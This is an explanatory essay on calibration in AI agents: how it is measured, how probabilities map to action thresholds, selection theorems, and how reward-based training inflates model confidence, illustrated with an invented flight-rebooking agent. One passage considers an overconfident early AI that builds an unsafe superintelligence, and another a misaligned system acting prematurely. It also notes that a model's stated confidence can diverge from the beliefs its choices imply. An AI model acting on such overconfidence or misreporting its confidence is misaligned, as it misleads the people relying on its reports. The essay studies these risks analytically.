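# Whether capable agents need calibrated uncertainty, and how calibration affects willingness to act

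## What calibration is and how a probability becomes a decision

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. The same idea applies to the estimates that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people by taking their own actions, make of whether those actions will succeed. People who study these agents disagree about whether an agent has to be calibrated about the risks of its own actions to be highly capable. They also disagree about whether being calibrated makes an agent hold back, or ask for clarification, when the stakes are uncertain.

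Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel her evening flight and book her on the afternoon one. If the switch works, she gets home a few hours early. But the agent might cancel the evening flight and then find that the afternoon flight is full, or that her old fare was non-refundable. Whether it should go ahead depends on how likely the switch is to succeed and how bad a failure would be.

"Capable" here means able to achieve goals across many kinds of task. The definition does not specify how an agent achieves them, so it does not by itself determine whether capability requires calibration.

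### Forecasts and outcomes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish a loose requirement from a strict one. The loose one is that a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should match the overall fraction of rainy days. The strict one, which is what calibration normally means, was set out by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982. It requires that, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days on which the forecast was t. A forecaster who gave high chances of rain on dry days and low chances on wet days could meet the loose requirement while falling far short of Dawid's.

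In the invented record below, three agents consider the same 200 rebooking requests. Half are simple and half are awkward, with two airlines and restrictive fares. Each agent states a chance of success for every request.

| Agent | Requests | Stated chance of success | Share that succeed if attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 simple | 95% | 95% |
| Informed | 100 awkward | 65% | 65% |
| Base-rate | all 200 | 80% | 80% |
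| Overconfident | 100 simple | 97% | 95% |
| Overconfident | 100 awkward | 91% | 65% |

The informed agent and the base-rate agent are both calibrated. The base-rate agent gives every request the overall success rate of 80%. Its forecasts are all the same, so they can't help anyone decide which requests to attempt. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. The overconfident agent discriminates exactly as well as the informed agent, since it also ranks the simple requests above the awkward ones, but its probabilities are too high.

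Overconfidence means systematically stating higher chances of being right or succeeding than the record supports. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measure it as the predicted success rate minus the true one. For the overconfident agent, that is 94% minus 80%, or 14 percentage points. One commenter in Hua's thread about overconfident AI on the discussion forum LessWrong rightly complained that people often say "overconfident" when they just mean "incorrect". An agent that feels sure a fare is refundable, and turns out to be wrong, has made a mistake, but it takes a run of cases to show overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated agent will be wrong on one in twenty of its 95% forecasts.

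### How researchers measure it

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. The overconfident agent has gaps of 2 and 26 points on groups of equal size, so its ECE is 0.14. The informed agent and the base-rate agent both have an ECE of 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The base-rate agent scores 0.5, and the informed and overconfident agents both score 0.73.

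Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice factual questions. They got the ECE that low by dividing the model's raw scores by 4.1 before turning them into probabilities, which makes extreme probabilities milder. The division doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so it doesn't change the AUROC. An outsider with a record of past answers can therefore often repair a model's calibration afterwards. Discrimination is harder to supply, because no rescaling will help the base-rate agent identify awkward requests.

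The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score mixes calibration and discrimination, and for grouped forecasts like those in the table it splits neatly:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration penalty − discrimination credit

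The term b is the base rate. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between stated and actual rates, and the discrimination credit is the average squared distance of each group's actual rate from b. With b at 0.8, the base-rate agent scores 0.16. The actual rates for the simple and awkward groups are each 0.15 from the base rate, so the informed agent gets a credit of 0.0225 and scores about 0.138. The overconfident agent gets the same credit but has a penalty of 0.034, so it scores about 0.172. This is worse than the base-rate agent's score, even though the overconfident agent can tell simple requests from awkward ones.

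Brier scores are hard to read, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts them into an index from 0 to 100%, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 70.6% on the benchmark ForecastBench, and the best AI systems in March 2026 scored 67.9%. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those.

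Some forecasts concern quantities. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, and a prediction set is a list of outcomes that should do the same. Coverage is how often the true value falls inside. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved 79.1% coverage. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested smaller and older models on rough estimation problems and found that 99% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. One of these models, GPT-4o-mini, had 63% coverage when asked for 90% intervals and 64% when asked for 99% intervals, so the stated level carried almost no information.

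High coverage alone does not make an interval useful. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value, but it is too uninformative to help anyone, much like the base-rate agent's forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. At the 90% level, the penalty is 20 times the distance of the miss.

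### The action threshold

None of these measures settles what an agent should do, which also depends on what success and failure are worth. Let success gain G, let failure lose L, and let doing nothing count as 0. If the chance of success is p, then acting is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above 0, that is, when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Gathering the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L, so the agent should act when

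p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose an early arrival is worth 1 to the traveller and losing both seats is worth −9. The threshold is then 0.9. A simple request with a 95% chance of success is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should attempt it. An awkward one with a 65% chance is worth 0.65 − 3.15 = −2.5. Later examples reuse this gain, loss and threshold.

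The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a model that gets 1 for a right answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. The threshold is λ/(1 + λ), and multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change it. It is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain and 0.99 when the loss is 99 times the gain.

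Examiners can use the formula in reverse, choosing the confidence threshold first and then setting the penalty to match. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, as in the traveller's case. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, a mistake scores the same as a blank, so the threshold falls to 0 and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks they examined use this kind of marking.

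The formula covers a choice between acting and not acting. An agent that can also ask the traveller what she wants has a third option, which has its own downside.

Under this rule, the informed agent attempts the 100 simple requests, succeeds on 95 and fails on 5, for a total of 95 − 45 = 50. The base-rate agent's estimate of 80% is always below the threshold, so it attempts nothing and scores 0. The overconfident agent's estimates are both above the 0.9 threshold, so it attempts everything and scores 160 − 360 = −200. If it had put the awkward requests at 85%, it would still have been overconfident by 20 points on them, but it would have made the same choices as the informed agent and scored the same 50, because miscalibration lowers an agent's score only when it pushes an estimate across the threshold.

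The regret from one wrong choice (how much worse it is than the best available choice) equals (G + L) times the gap between the probability and the threshold. For an awkward request, the regret is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so a hundred such requests account for the whole difference between 50 and −200. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score language models with this formula in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using the model's stated confidence as the probability.

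Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove more general results about agents that take a forecaster's probabilities at face value and choose the best action accordingly. For any such agent with payoffs between −1 and 1, regret relative to following the base rate is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. This comparison is undemanding, because an agent that follows the base rate makes no attempt to tell one case from another.

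A good Brier score offers even less protection. In their counterexample, an event happens on 50 of 100 occasions, and a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% is right 80 times. Her Brier score of 0.20 beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. The agent can bet on the event, to win 0.9 or lose 0.1, or against it, to win 0.1 or lose 0.9. An agent that follows the base rate always bets on the event and makes 40, while one that follows the forecaster makes 30, because her forecasts of 0% are wrong one time in five and each of those errors loses 0.9.

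The same authors show that calibration is sufficient for their guarantee but not necessary. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to events that happen half the time, then shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount towards what actually happens. Each forecast value occurs only once, so the measured calibration error is very large, yet agents relying on the forecasts still have low regret.

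### Belief, statement and action

People arguing about calibration often conflate what an agent believes, what it says it believes and what it does. For a language model, belief means its internal estimate, which researchers try to infer from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or from its activations. The statement is the number it gives when someone asks how sure it is, and the action is what it chooses to do, such as whether to cancel a flight.

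A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide later whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across eight pairings of model and test, confidence ratings on a labelled scale predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For confidence derived from answer probabilities, the median difference was 0.018. An agent's "90% sure" may therefore be a better indication of whether it will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is correct.

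A model's actions may also not match its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues told models in the prompt the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the value of a right one. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their readiness to answer changed much. On a very hard exam, applying the threshold formula to their stated confidence would have reduced the losses of all ten models tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' unstated estimates may have fitted their choices better than their stated confidence did.

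Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions roughly matched their estimated chances of success, but the decisions were still poor because those estimates were too high. Better calibration would help these models, but it would do little for a model that doesn't act on its own estimates.

Kumaran and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's internal confidence estimates can drive its actions. They altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. They also inferred a threshold for GPT-4o, which abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, under a prompt that urged it to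 be safe rather than sorry. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.77 fits an agent for which a wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. But an observer cannot tell from a single refusal whether the agent's estimate was low or its threshold was high.

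## The view that a capable agent must be calibrated

Some people argue that an agent can't become highly capable while staying badly calibrated about its own actions. They reason that a capable agent would correct its own overconfidence, that scientific work demands careful handling of uncertainty, and that bad probabilities lead to bad decisions. Theorems also show that any agent that does well on certain tasks must be able to predict the outcomes those tasks depend on.

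### Self-correction

In online debates about AI risk, some people argue that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would notice its own overconfidence after a few bad experiences and learn to correct it. A hard project, such as designing a more powerful AI system, involves many smaller tasks and choices about which approach to try next. An overconfident agent would keep pursuing approaches that fail. The more of the smaller tasks an agent gets right, the stranger it would be if it kept making the same simple mistake in all of them. Correcting the mistake would also be very easy, since the agent could just lower its estimates.

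This argument concerns overconfidence across all areas. Its proponents accept that a capable agent might predict badly in areas where it has few outcomes to learn from. They require the agent to learn from its mistakes only about as well as a person would.

The rebooking example supports the claim that large errors are easy to notice. The overconfident agent gives awkward requests a 91% chance of success, but only 65% of them succeed, or 13 in a typical run of 20. If 91% were right, a run of 20 would have 13 or fewer successes only about once in 800 runs. Errors about rare failures take much longer to notice. An agent that puts its risk of failure at 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 100, has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure.

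Lowering every estimate by the same amount is a poor correction. The agent is overconfident by 14 points on average. If it subtracts 14 points from every estimate, it gives 83% for simple requests, which is 12 points too low, and 77% for awkward ones, which is 12 points too high. Its ECE falls only from 0.14 to 0.12. Both estimates are now below the 0.9 threshold, so the agent attempts nothing. It avoids the loss of 200 but misses the gain of 50 that the informed agent makes.

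The agent can do better by checking what happened in the past when it gave each figure, and replacing 97% with 95% and 91% with 65%. It then matches the informed agent exactly. This correction takes almost no extra work, because the agent can already tell simple requests from awkward ones and only needs a record of how similar requests turned out.

So the argument depends on whether the agent has such a record and uses it. Language models learn mostly during training, and later use doesn't automatically change them. One defender concedes that today's models largely lack ongoing learning, but expects highly capable agents to have it. Critics doubt that agents or their developers will always make even easy corrections.

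### Epistemic efficiency

People on both sides of this debate use the idea of epistemic efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't predict the direction of its errors there. A superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But nobody should be able to predict that it will overestimate the number by 10%, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. Similarly, the prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

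One commenter on the Arbital entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient in this sense. The commenter assumes that it never keeps a bias it knows about, and that it predicts its own errors better than humans can. If humans could predict one of its biases, it could too, and would already have removed that bias.

Efficiency is a different property from calibration. The base-rate agent is calibrated, but it is not efficient relative to anyone who can tell simple requests from awkward ones, because that person can predict that its 80% estimate will be too low for the simple ones and too high for the awkward ones. An agent can also be efficient relative to humans and still be miscalibrated, if nobody has the data to detect the error. But where humans have a long record of an agent's forecasts, efficiency rules out overconfidence, because they could predict that bias.

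The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on its second assumption, which a superintelligence may satisfy by definition but a merely capable agent might not. Kumaran and colleagues repaired GPT-4o's calibration by rescaling its scores. They could predict a bias that the model had not removed, so GPT-4o was not efficient relative to them. Corporations are not efficient either, as Arbital points out, yet they can do a great deal that no individual can. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had recognised the mistake long before the company corrected it.

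Another commenter on the entry objects that few conclusions about powerful AI depend on efficiency, since an AI system can be economically valuable or raise safety problems without being smarter than people in every way. The self-correction argument can still hold, because it requires only that the agent learn from its mistakes as well as people do. But it then doesn't guarantee that the agent's remaining errors are too small to matter.

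### Weighing scientific hypotheses

Another argument for the view comes from scientific research. An agent that does science has to consider several conflicting hypotheses and shift its confidence between them as evidence comes in. It also has to choose experiments whose likely benefits outweigh their risks, and estimate those risks before it knows which hypothesis is true. An agent that couldn't represent its own uncertainty would do both badly.

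The standard model of such reasoning is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and multiplies it by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent wants to run a large batch of a chemical reaction. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the mixture is stable, in which case 1% of batches explode, and a 20% chance that it is unstable, in which case 30% do. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. An agent that considered only the more likely hypothesis would put the risk at 1%. The agent can first run small test batches, which we assume explode just as often but do no harm. If it runs ten and none of them explodes, the chance that the mixture is unstable falls to 0.8%, and the risk for the large batch falls to 1.2%.

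But an agent can be good at finding the right hypothesis without being calibrated. Suppose a second agent counts every piece of evidence twice. As the safe tests accumulate, both agents become more confident that the mixture is stable, and with enough evidence both will generally settle on the truth. But if each agent runs the large batch once it puts the chance of instability below 1%, the first will wait for ten safe tests, while the second will go ahead after five, when the correct figure is still 4.2%. Both could publish the same conclusion about the mixture, even though the second took a much larger risk to reach it.

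Science also involves choosing among plans, and here the case for calibration is stronger. Suppose an agent considers ten experiments, each with a 70% chance of success. Its estimates are noisy, so it rates each one at either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. But the agent picks the experiment with the highest rating, which will almost always be 80%, so it is overconfident by 10 points about nearly everything it does. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. An agent that met Dawid's strict requirement would avoid it here, because it would know that the experiments it rates at 80% succeed only 70% of the time. Agents need this kind of calibration more when they search through more plans.

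Some people who argue from science want the agent to go beyond calibration. Because an agent's priors are partly guesses, and any scientific model holds only within limits the agent may not know exactly, they recommend shifting the priors towards whichever hypothesis makes the agent's plan look worse. If the agent doubled its prior for instability to 40%, its estimate of the risk would rise from 6.8% to 12.6%. That might be wise when a mistake would be disastrous. But if 20% was the right figure, the agent would now be overstating its risks, so this is an argument for caution as well as for calibration.

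### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, which may suggest that a capable agent that reasons in a Bayesian way must be calibrated. A coherent Bayesian's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and she updates them on evidence in the standard way. When she gives a 30% chance of rain, that is her probability given everything she has seen. She is certain that the surprises in each direction will even out in the long run, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast.

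This result requires her to learn how each forecast turned out before she makes the next one. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, reviewed the case without such feedback, where a coherent Bayesian who regards events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose the rebooking agent thinks there is an 80% chance that an airline's booking system will work all day and a 20% chance that it will be down all day. If the agent has to forecast in the morning whether each of 100 requests will succeed, it should give each one 80%. But it already knows that either all or none will succeed, so it is certain to be miscalibrated that day. If it sees the result of the first request before forecasting the rest, it can give them 100% or 0%.

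Dawid's result is about the forecaster's expectations, which may be wrong even when she gets feedback. Suppose an agent is certain that each awkward request has an independent 91% chance of success, and it succeeds at 650 out of 1,000. If the agent is coherent, it concludes that it was extraordinarily unlucky and predicts 91% again for the next request, because its prior gave no probability to any other success rate. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) argues more generally that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of her own prior. She can learn about the events from a record of miscalibration, but she will never change her method of inference because of it.

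This is a problem for anyone who combines the Bayesian argument with the self-correction argument. An agent that corrects its overconfidence has to treat its own forecasts as evidence that its method might be faulty. It can do this within the Bayesian framework only if its prior already allowed for that kind of error. Otherwise it has to adjust its probabilities by a rule from outside the framework, such as the table of past results that corrected the overconfident rebooking agent.

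Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting rule is miscalibrated in some possible world. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives the example of a world where it snows every day that the forecaster gives snow a chance below 50%, and never snows on other days.

Belot proves that such failures are typical in a mathematical sense. The argument can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days. One tries to keep the forecaster calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, tries to prevent it. On each turn, the spoiler can add enough badly forecast days to push the forecaster's average error above 0.25, either on the days when she gave snow less than a 50% chance or on the rest. However long the first player spends bringing the error back down, the spoiler can always raise it again, so the spoiler wins. Belot concludes that Bayesians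 are certain they will become calibrated, even though they typically fail to.

"Typical" in this sense doesn't mean "frequent", though, and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Belot accepts that the result poses no special problem for practical statisticians. The result would matter more to an agent facing an opponent who can see and exploit its probabilities, such as a fraudster who submits only the requests that the agent is most confident about. For an agent in an ordinary environment, the lesson from Dawid and his critics is that coherent reasoning leads to calibration only if the agent's prior also fits the world reasonably well.

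### What bad probabilities cost

The argument from regret avoids these difficulties because it concerns the decisions that follow from an agent's probabilities, however the agent arrived at them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) explains that someone who accepts only bets that look favourable according to a calibrated forecaster can't lose money in the long run. If the forecaster is miscalibrated, some bets that look favourable will lose, as the overconfident agent's awkward rebookings did.

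Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an agent's regret is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. On the occasions when the forecast was p, the event happened some fraction q of the time. The agent chose the action that would be best if the chance were p, but another action may have been better at q. Each action's payoff is between −1 and 1, so the difference between two actions' payoffs is between −2 and 2, whether or not the event happens. The average advantage of one action over the other can therefore change by at most 4 as the chance of the event goes from 0 to 1. Since the other action had no advantage at p, its advantage at q is at most 4 times the gap between p and q.

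Summing this over all the forecasts gives a limit of four times the total calibration error. An agent that knew q for each group would do at least as well as one that knew only the overall base rate, so the same limit applies to regret measured against the base rate.

In the traveller's case, the payoffs run from −9 to 1, so they must be divided by 9 to fit the theorem. The overconfident agent's total calibration error over the 200 requests is 100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.26 = 28, so its regret is at most 4 × 28 × 9 = 1,008 in the original units. Its actual regret is 200, the difference between its score and the base-rate agent's score of 0, so the bound holds but is very loose. The informed agent has no calibration error, so by the theorem it does at least as well as the base-rate agent.

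Calibration is therefore sufficient to avoid a certain kind of loss, but the example of slightly shifted forecasts showed that it isn't necessary. An agent that faces only one action threshold needs even less, because errors in its forecasts do no harm unless they move a forecast across that threshold.

A general-purpose agent, by contrast, will face decisions with many different stakes. Whenever the threshold falls between 65% and 91%, the overconfident agent would attempt an awkward request that it should leave alone. Kleinberg and colleagues define a forecaster's U-calibration error as the largest regret that any agent with payoffs between −1 and 1 could suffer from trusting the forecasts. One can estimate this error to within a factor of two by checking only agents with a single threshold and taking the largest regret among them. The wider the range of stakes an agent faces, the closer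 it comes to needing accurate probabilities everywhere.

Even so, good decisions can be easier to guarantee than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method's total calibration error over T forecasts grows at least as fast as T to the power 0.528. Their own method keeps U-calibration error to about the square root of T. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are roughly 1,500 for calibration and 1,000 for U-calibration. An agent that learned only from the results of its decisions might therefore learn to choose well without ever becoming calibrated in the strict sense.

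### What good performance requires inside the agent

Showing that calibration is necessary requires starting from good performance and working backwards to what the agent must know. Selection theorems do this by proving that any agent that performs well enough on certain tasks must have a certain internal structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several such theorems. Earlier work had shown that an ideal agent can make its decisions by keeping track of probabilities, but left open whether an agent could do just as well without doing so.

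Nayebi's starting point is a simple bet. The agent chooses between betting that an event will happen and betting that it won't, and it succeeds if it is right. The margin, m, is the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet therefore succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. Let w be the probability that the agent takes the worse bet. Each time it does so, its chance of success drops by 2m, so overall it succeeds with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi defines regret, δ, as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. Dividing 2mw by ½ + m gives the lemma:

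δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

An observer who knows the agent's regret and the margin can use this formula to work out how often the agent bets wrongly. The table shows the results when regret is at most 0.05.

| Margin | Chance of the likelier outcome | Highest possible chance of a wrong bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 51% | No limit |

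With a margin of 0.3, the agent can take the wrong bet at most about 6.7% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, it could take the wrong bet every time and its regret would still be only 0.039, so the formula does not limit its mistakes. An agent that performs well must therefore usually choose correctly in clear cases, but not necessarily in close ones.

Nayebi then uses many bets to recover the agent's model of the world, meaning the probability it assigns to each result of each action. In the simplest version, the agent can see the full state of its environment, and the environment's rules don't change. Before making n attempts at some action, the agent commits to predicting either that at most k attempts will have a certain result or that more than k will. An observer offers this choice for every k from 0 to n and notes where the agent switches predictions.

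Suppose the action is attempting an awkward rebooking and n is 100. An agent that knows the true chance is 65% will bet on "more than k" for every k up to 64, and on "at most k" from 65 on. Nayebi's formula turns this into an estimate of 0.645. An agent that believes the chance is 91% will switch at 91 instead, and the estimate will be 0.905. It will also lose a lot of bets, because it takes the wrong side for every k from 65 to 90. Its average regret is about 0.23. On this set of tasks, an agent that was badly overconfident about its own actions couldn't perform well, as defenders of the view would hope.

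The general theorem limits the average error in the recovered probabilities:

average error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), where γ is the cut-off, between 0 and ½, above which a margin counts as clear. If γ is 0.3, then c is 0.75 and t is 2. With an average regret of 0.05, the first two terms total about 0.27 for 100 attempts and 0.09 for 10,000. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model. When n is 1, the bound is too large to rule anything out, which fits Nayebi's point that an agent pursuing only immediate goals doesn't need an accurate model.

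These are averages over every state, action and result. An average error of 0.09 would be tolerable for many purposes, but it is too large to distinguish a 1% risk of disaster from a 5% risk. An agent could also make much larger errors about a few dangerous actions if it were accurate about the many harmless ones. Regret in these theorems depends only on how often the agent succeeds, so a disastrous failure counts the same as a trivial one.

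In more realistic settings, the agent can't see everything that matters. Nayebi shows that a successful agent must remember whatever changes the right bet. Suppose the same booking page appears in two conversations, but in one the traveller mentioned earlier that her fare was non-refundable. Rebooking has an 80% chance of success in one conversation and a 20% chance in the other. An agent that has forgotten her remark will bet the same way in both, so its average regret across the two will be at least 0.375.

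However, an agent can remember enough to choose the right bet without knowing the exact probability. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on even-money bets don't, in general, reveal an agent's probabilities. The informed agent and the overconfident agent would both bet on success for every rebooking request, because 65%, 91%, 95% and 97% are all above one half. An observer couldn't tell from their choices that the overconfident agent was 26 points too high on the awkward requests.

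Nayebi's next theorem solves this problem by varying the odds. The agent repeatedly chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. In this example, the lotteries have chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The informed agent bets on an awkward request when offered the first three lotteries and enters the last two. The observer therefore estimates the probability as three-fifths, or 60%, which is close to the true 65%. The overconfident agent bets on the request all five times, so the observer's estimate is 100%.

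The theorem guarantees that the recovered probabilities are accurate if average regret across many lotteries is low enough, but the guarantee is weak unless regret is very low. The average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²), where K is the number of lotteries. With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.05, that allows a typical error of about 32 percentage points. In the example above, turning down the 70% lottery lowers the overconfident agent's chance of success by only 5 points, and turning down the 90% lottery lowers it by 25. Its average regret over the five choices is just 0.07, so an agent can be seriously overconfident and still win almost as often as an ideal one.

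As Nayebi stresses, the conclusion depends on which tasks the agent has to do well on. If 99 of every 100 requests are certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, an agent that always bets on success has an average regret of only 0.01, even though it can't recognise the request that will fail. Nayebi's assumptions exclude tests this lopsided, but many of the tasks that people give to AI agents may resemble it. To perform well, an agent must make the distinctions that its tasks test. Its probabilities would have to be accurate in general only if those tasks covered a wide range of actions and stakes and the agent did extremely well on them.

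Even then, the observer infers the probabilities from the agent's choices, and none of the bets reward or penalise what the agent says about its confidence. An agent could choose correctly between every request and every lottery and still tell the traveller it was 99% sure her new booking would go through, when its choices implied a lower probability.

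## The view that an agent can be capable and miscalibrated

The selection theorems are consistent with an agent that succeeds at most of its tasks while misjudging its chances of success. Some people expect the first very powerful AI systems to be like this, partly because of how developers train such systems and partly because of models of competition in which overconfident players win.

### Overconfidence without bad goals

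One worry is that early transformative AI, the first systems powerful enough to reshape society, could want exactly what its developers want and still cause a disaster. Such a system might build a superintelligence or set up a new institution because it wrongly believed it knew how to make the result safe. Researchers looking inside the system for signs of deception might find none, since it would believe what it told them.

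According to the self-correction argument, a system this capable would already have noticed its overconfidence and lowered its estimates. Critics answer that calibration is only one of several useful traits. They point out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, perhaps because working on other skills helped them more. An agent might also notice its overconfidence but be unable to remove it without getting worse at something else.

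Defenders of the argument attribute the overconfidence seen among successful people to selection. Suppose 1,000 overconfident people and 1,000 calibrated ones each consider starting a business that has a 5% chance of making them rich. All the overconfident people go ahead, but only 100 of the calibrated ones do. About 50 overconfident people and 5 calibrated ones get rich, so ten in eleven of the rich are overconfident, even if the average founder lost money. Defenders also deny that calibration competes with other skills, because overconfidence takes little effort to correct.

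The critics' better examples are of agents that are miscalibrated in particular areas. An agent that interprets images badly may struggle to find out whether its physical repairs worked, while a person can just look. People may also notice before the agent does that it performs badly on a certain group of cases, because they need fewer examples to see a pattern. And an agent may never have checked its record on a question that didn't matter until recently.

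Errors like these are consistent with the self-correction argument, which concerns only general overconfidence. But errors in one area can be harmful while barely affecting an agent's overall calibration. Suppose the rebooking agent handles 2,000 requests and is perfectly calibrated on all but 10, which involve transit visas. It gives those a 95% chance of success, but the true figure is 40%. Its ECE is below 0.003. Each visa request it attempts loses 5 on average, so the ten cancel the gain from 100 simple requests.

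The two sides therefore disagree less about calibration in general than about whether the dangerous decisions will fall in areas where an agent predicts well. Nobody has a record of past attempts to build a safe superintelligence, so even defenders would probably expect poor predictions there. They can still argue that research on this scale requires learning efficiently from little data, and that an agent that can't do this would get stuck long before it became dangerous. One critic estimates about a 30% chance that the first dangerous systems will learn from mistakes much less efficiently than humans.

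Overconfidence could also limit the damage from a system with bad goals, since the system might act too early and fail where people could see it. This is less reassuring if the system shares its developers' goals, because they may be as confident in its plan as it is.

### How training for success can distort confidence

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the reward usually comes only at the end of an attempt. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same problem. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, then applies that score to every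 step.

Suppose the rebooking agent assumes, without checking, that a fare is refundable, and it happens to be right. Training reinforces the assumption along with the steps that led to success. Over many attempts, a harmful habit will appear more often in failures, and training will discourage it. But if 95% of the fares in training are refundable, the assumption rarely causes a failure, so training does little to make the agent start checking.

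Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how this kind of training affects confidence by training Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but not by enough to match, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

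They argue that the rise follows from rewarding only correct answers. Unless something in the training also rewards variety, the model ends up putting all its probability on a single response that earned the reward. It can then be just as sure of a wrong response to a slightly different problem. Ma and colleagues also prove that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the changes that would improve its accuracy partly conflict with those that would improve its calibration.

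A common remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right, so in theory there is no tradeoff between accuracy and calibration.

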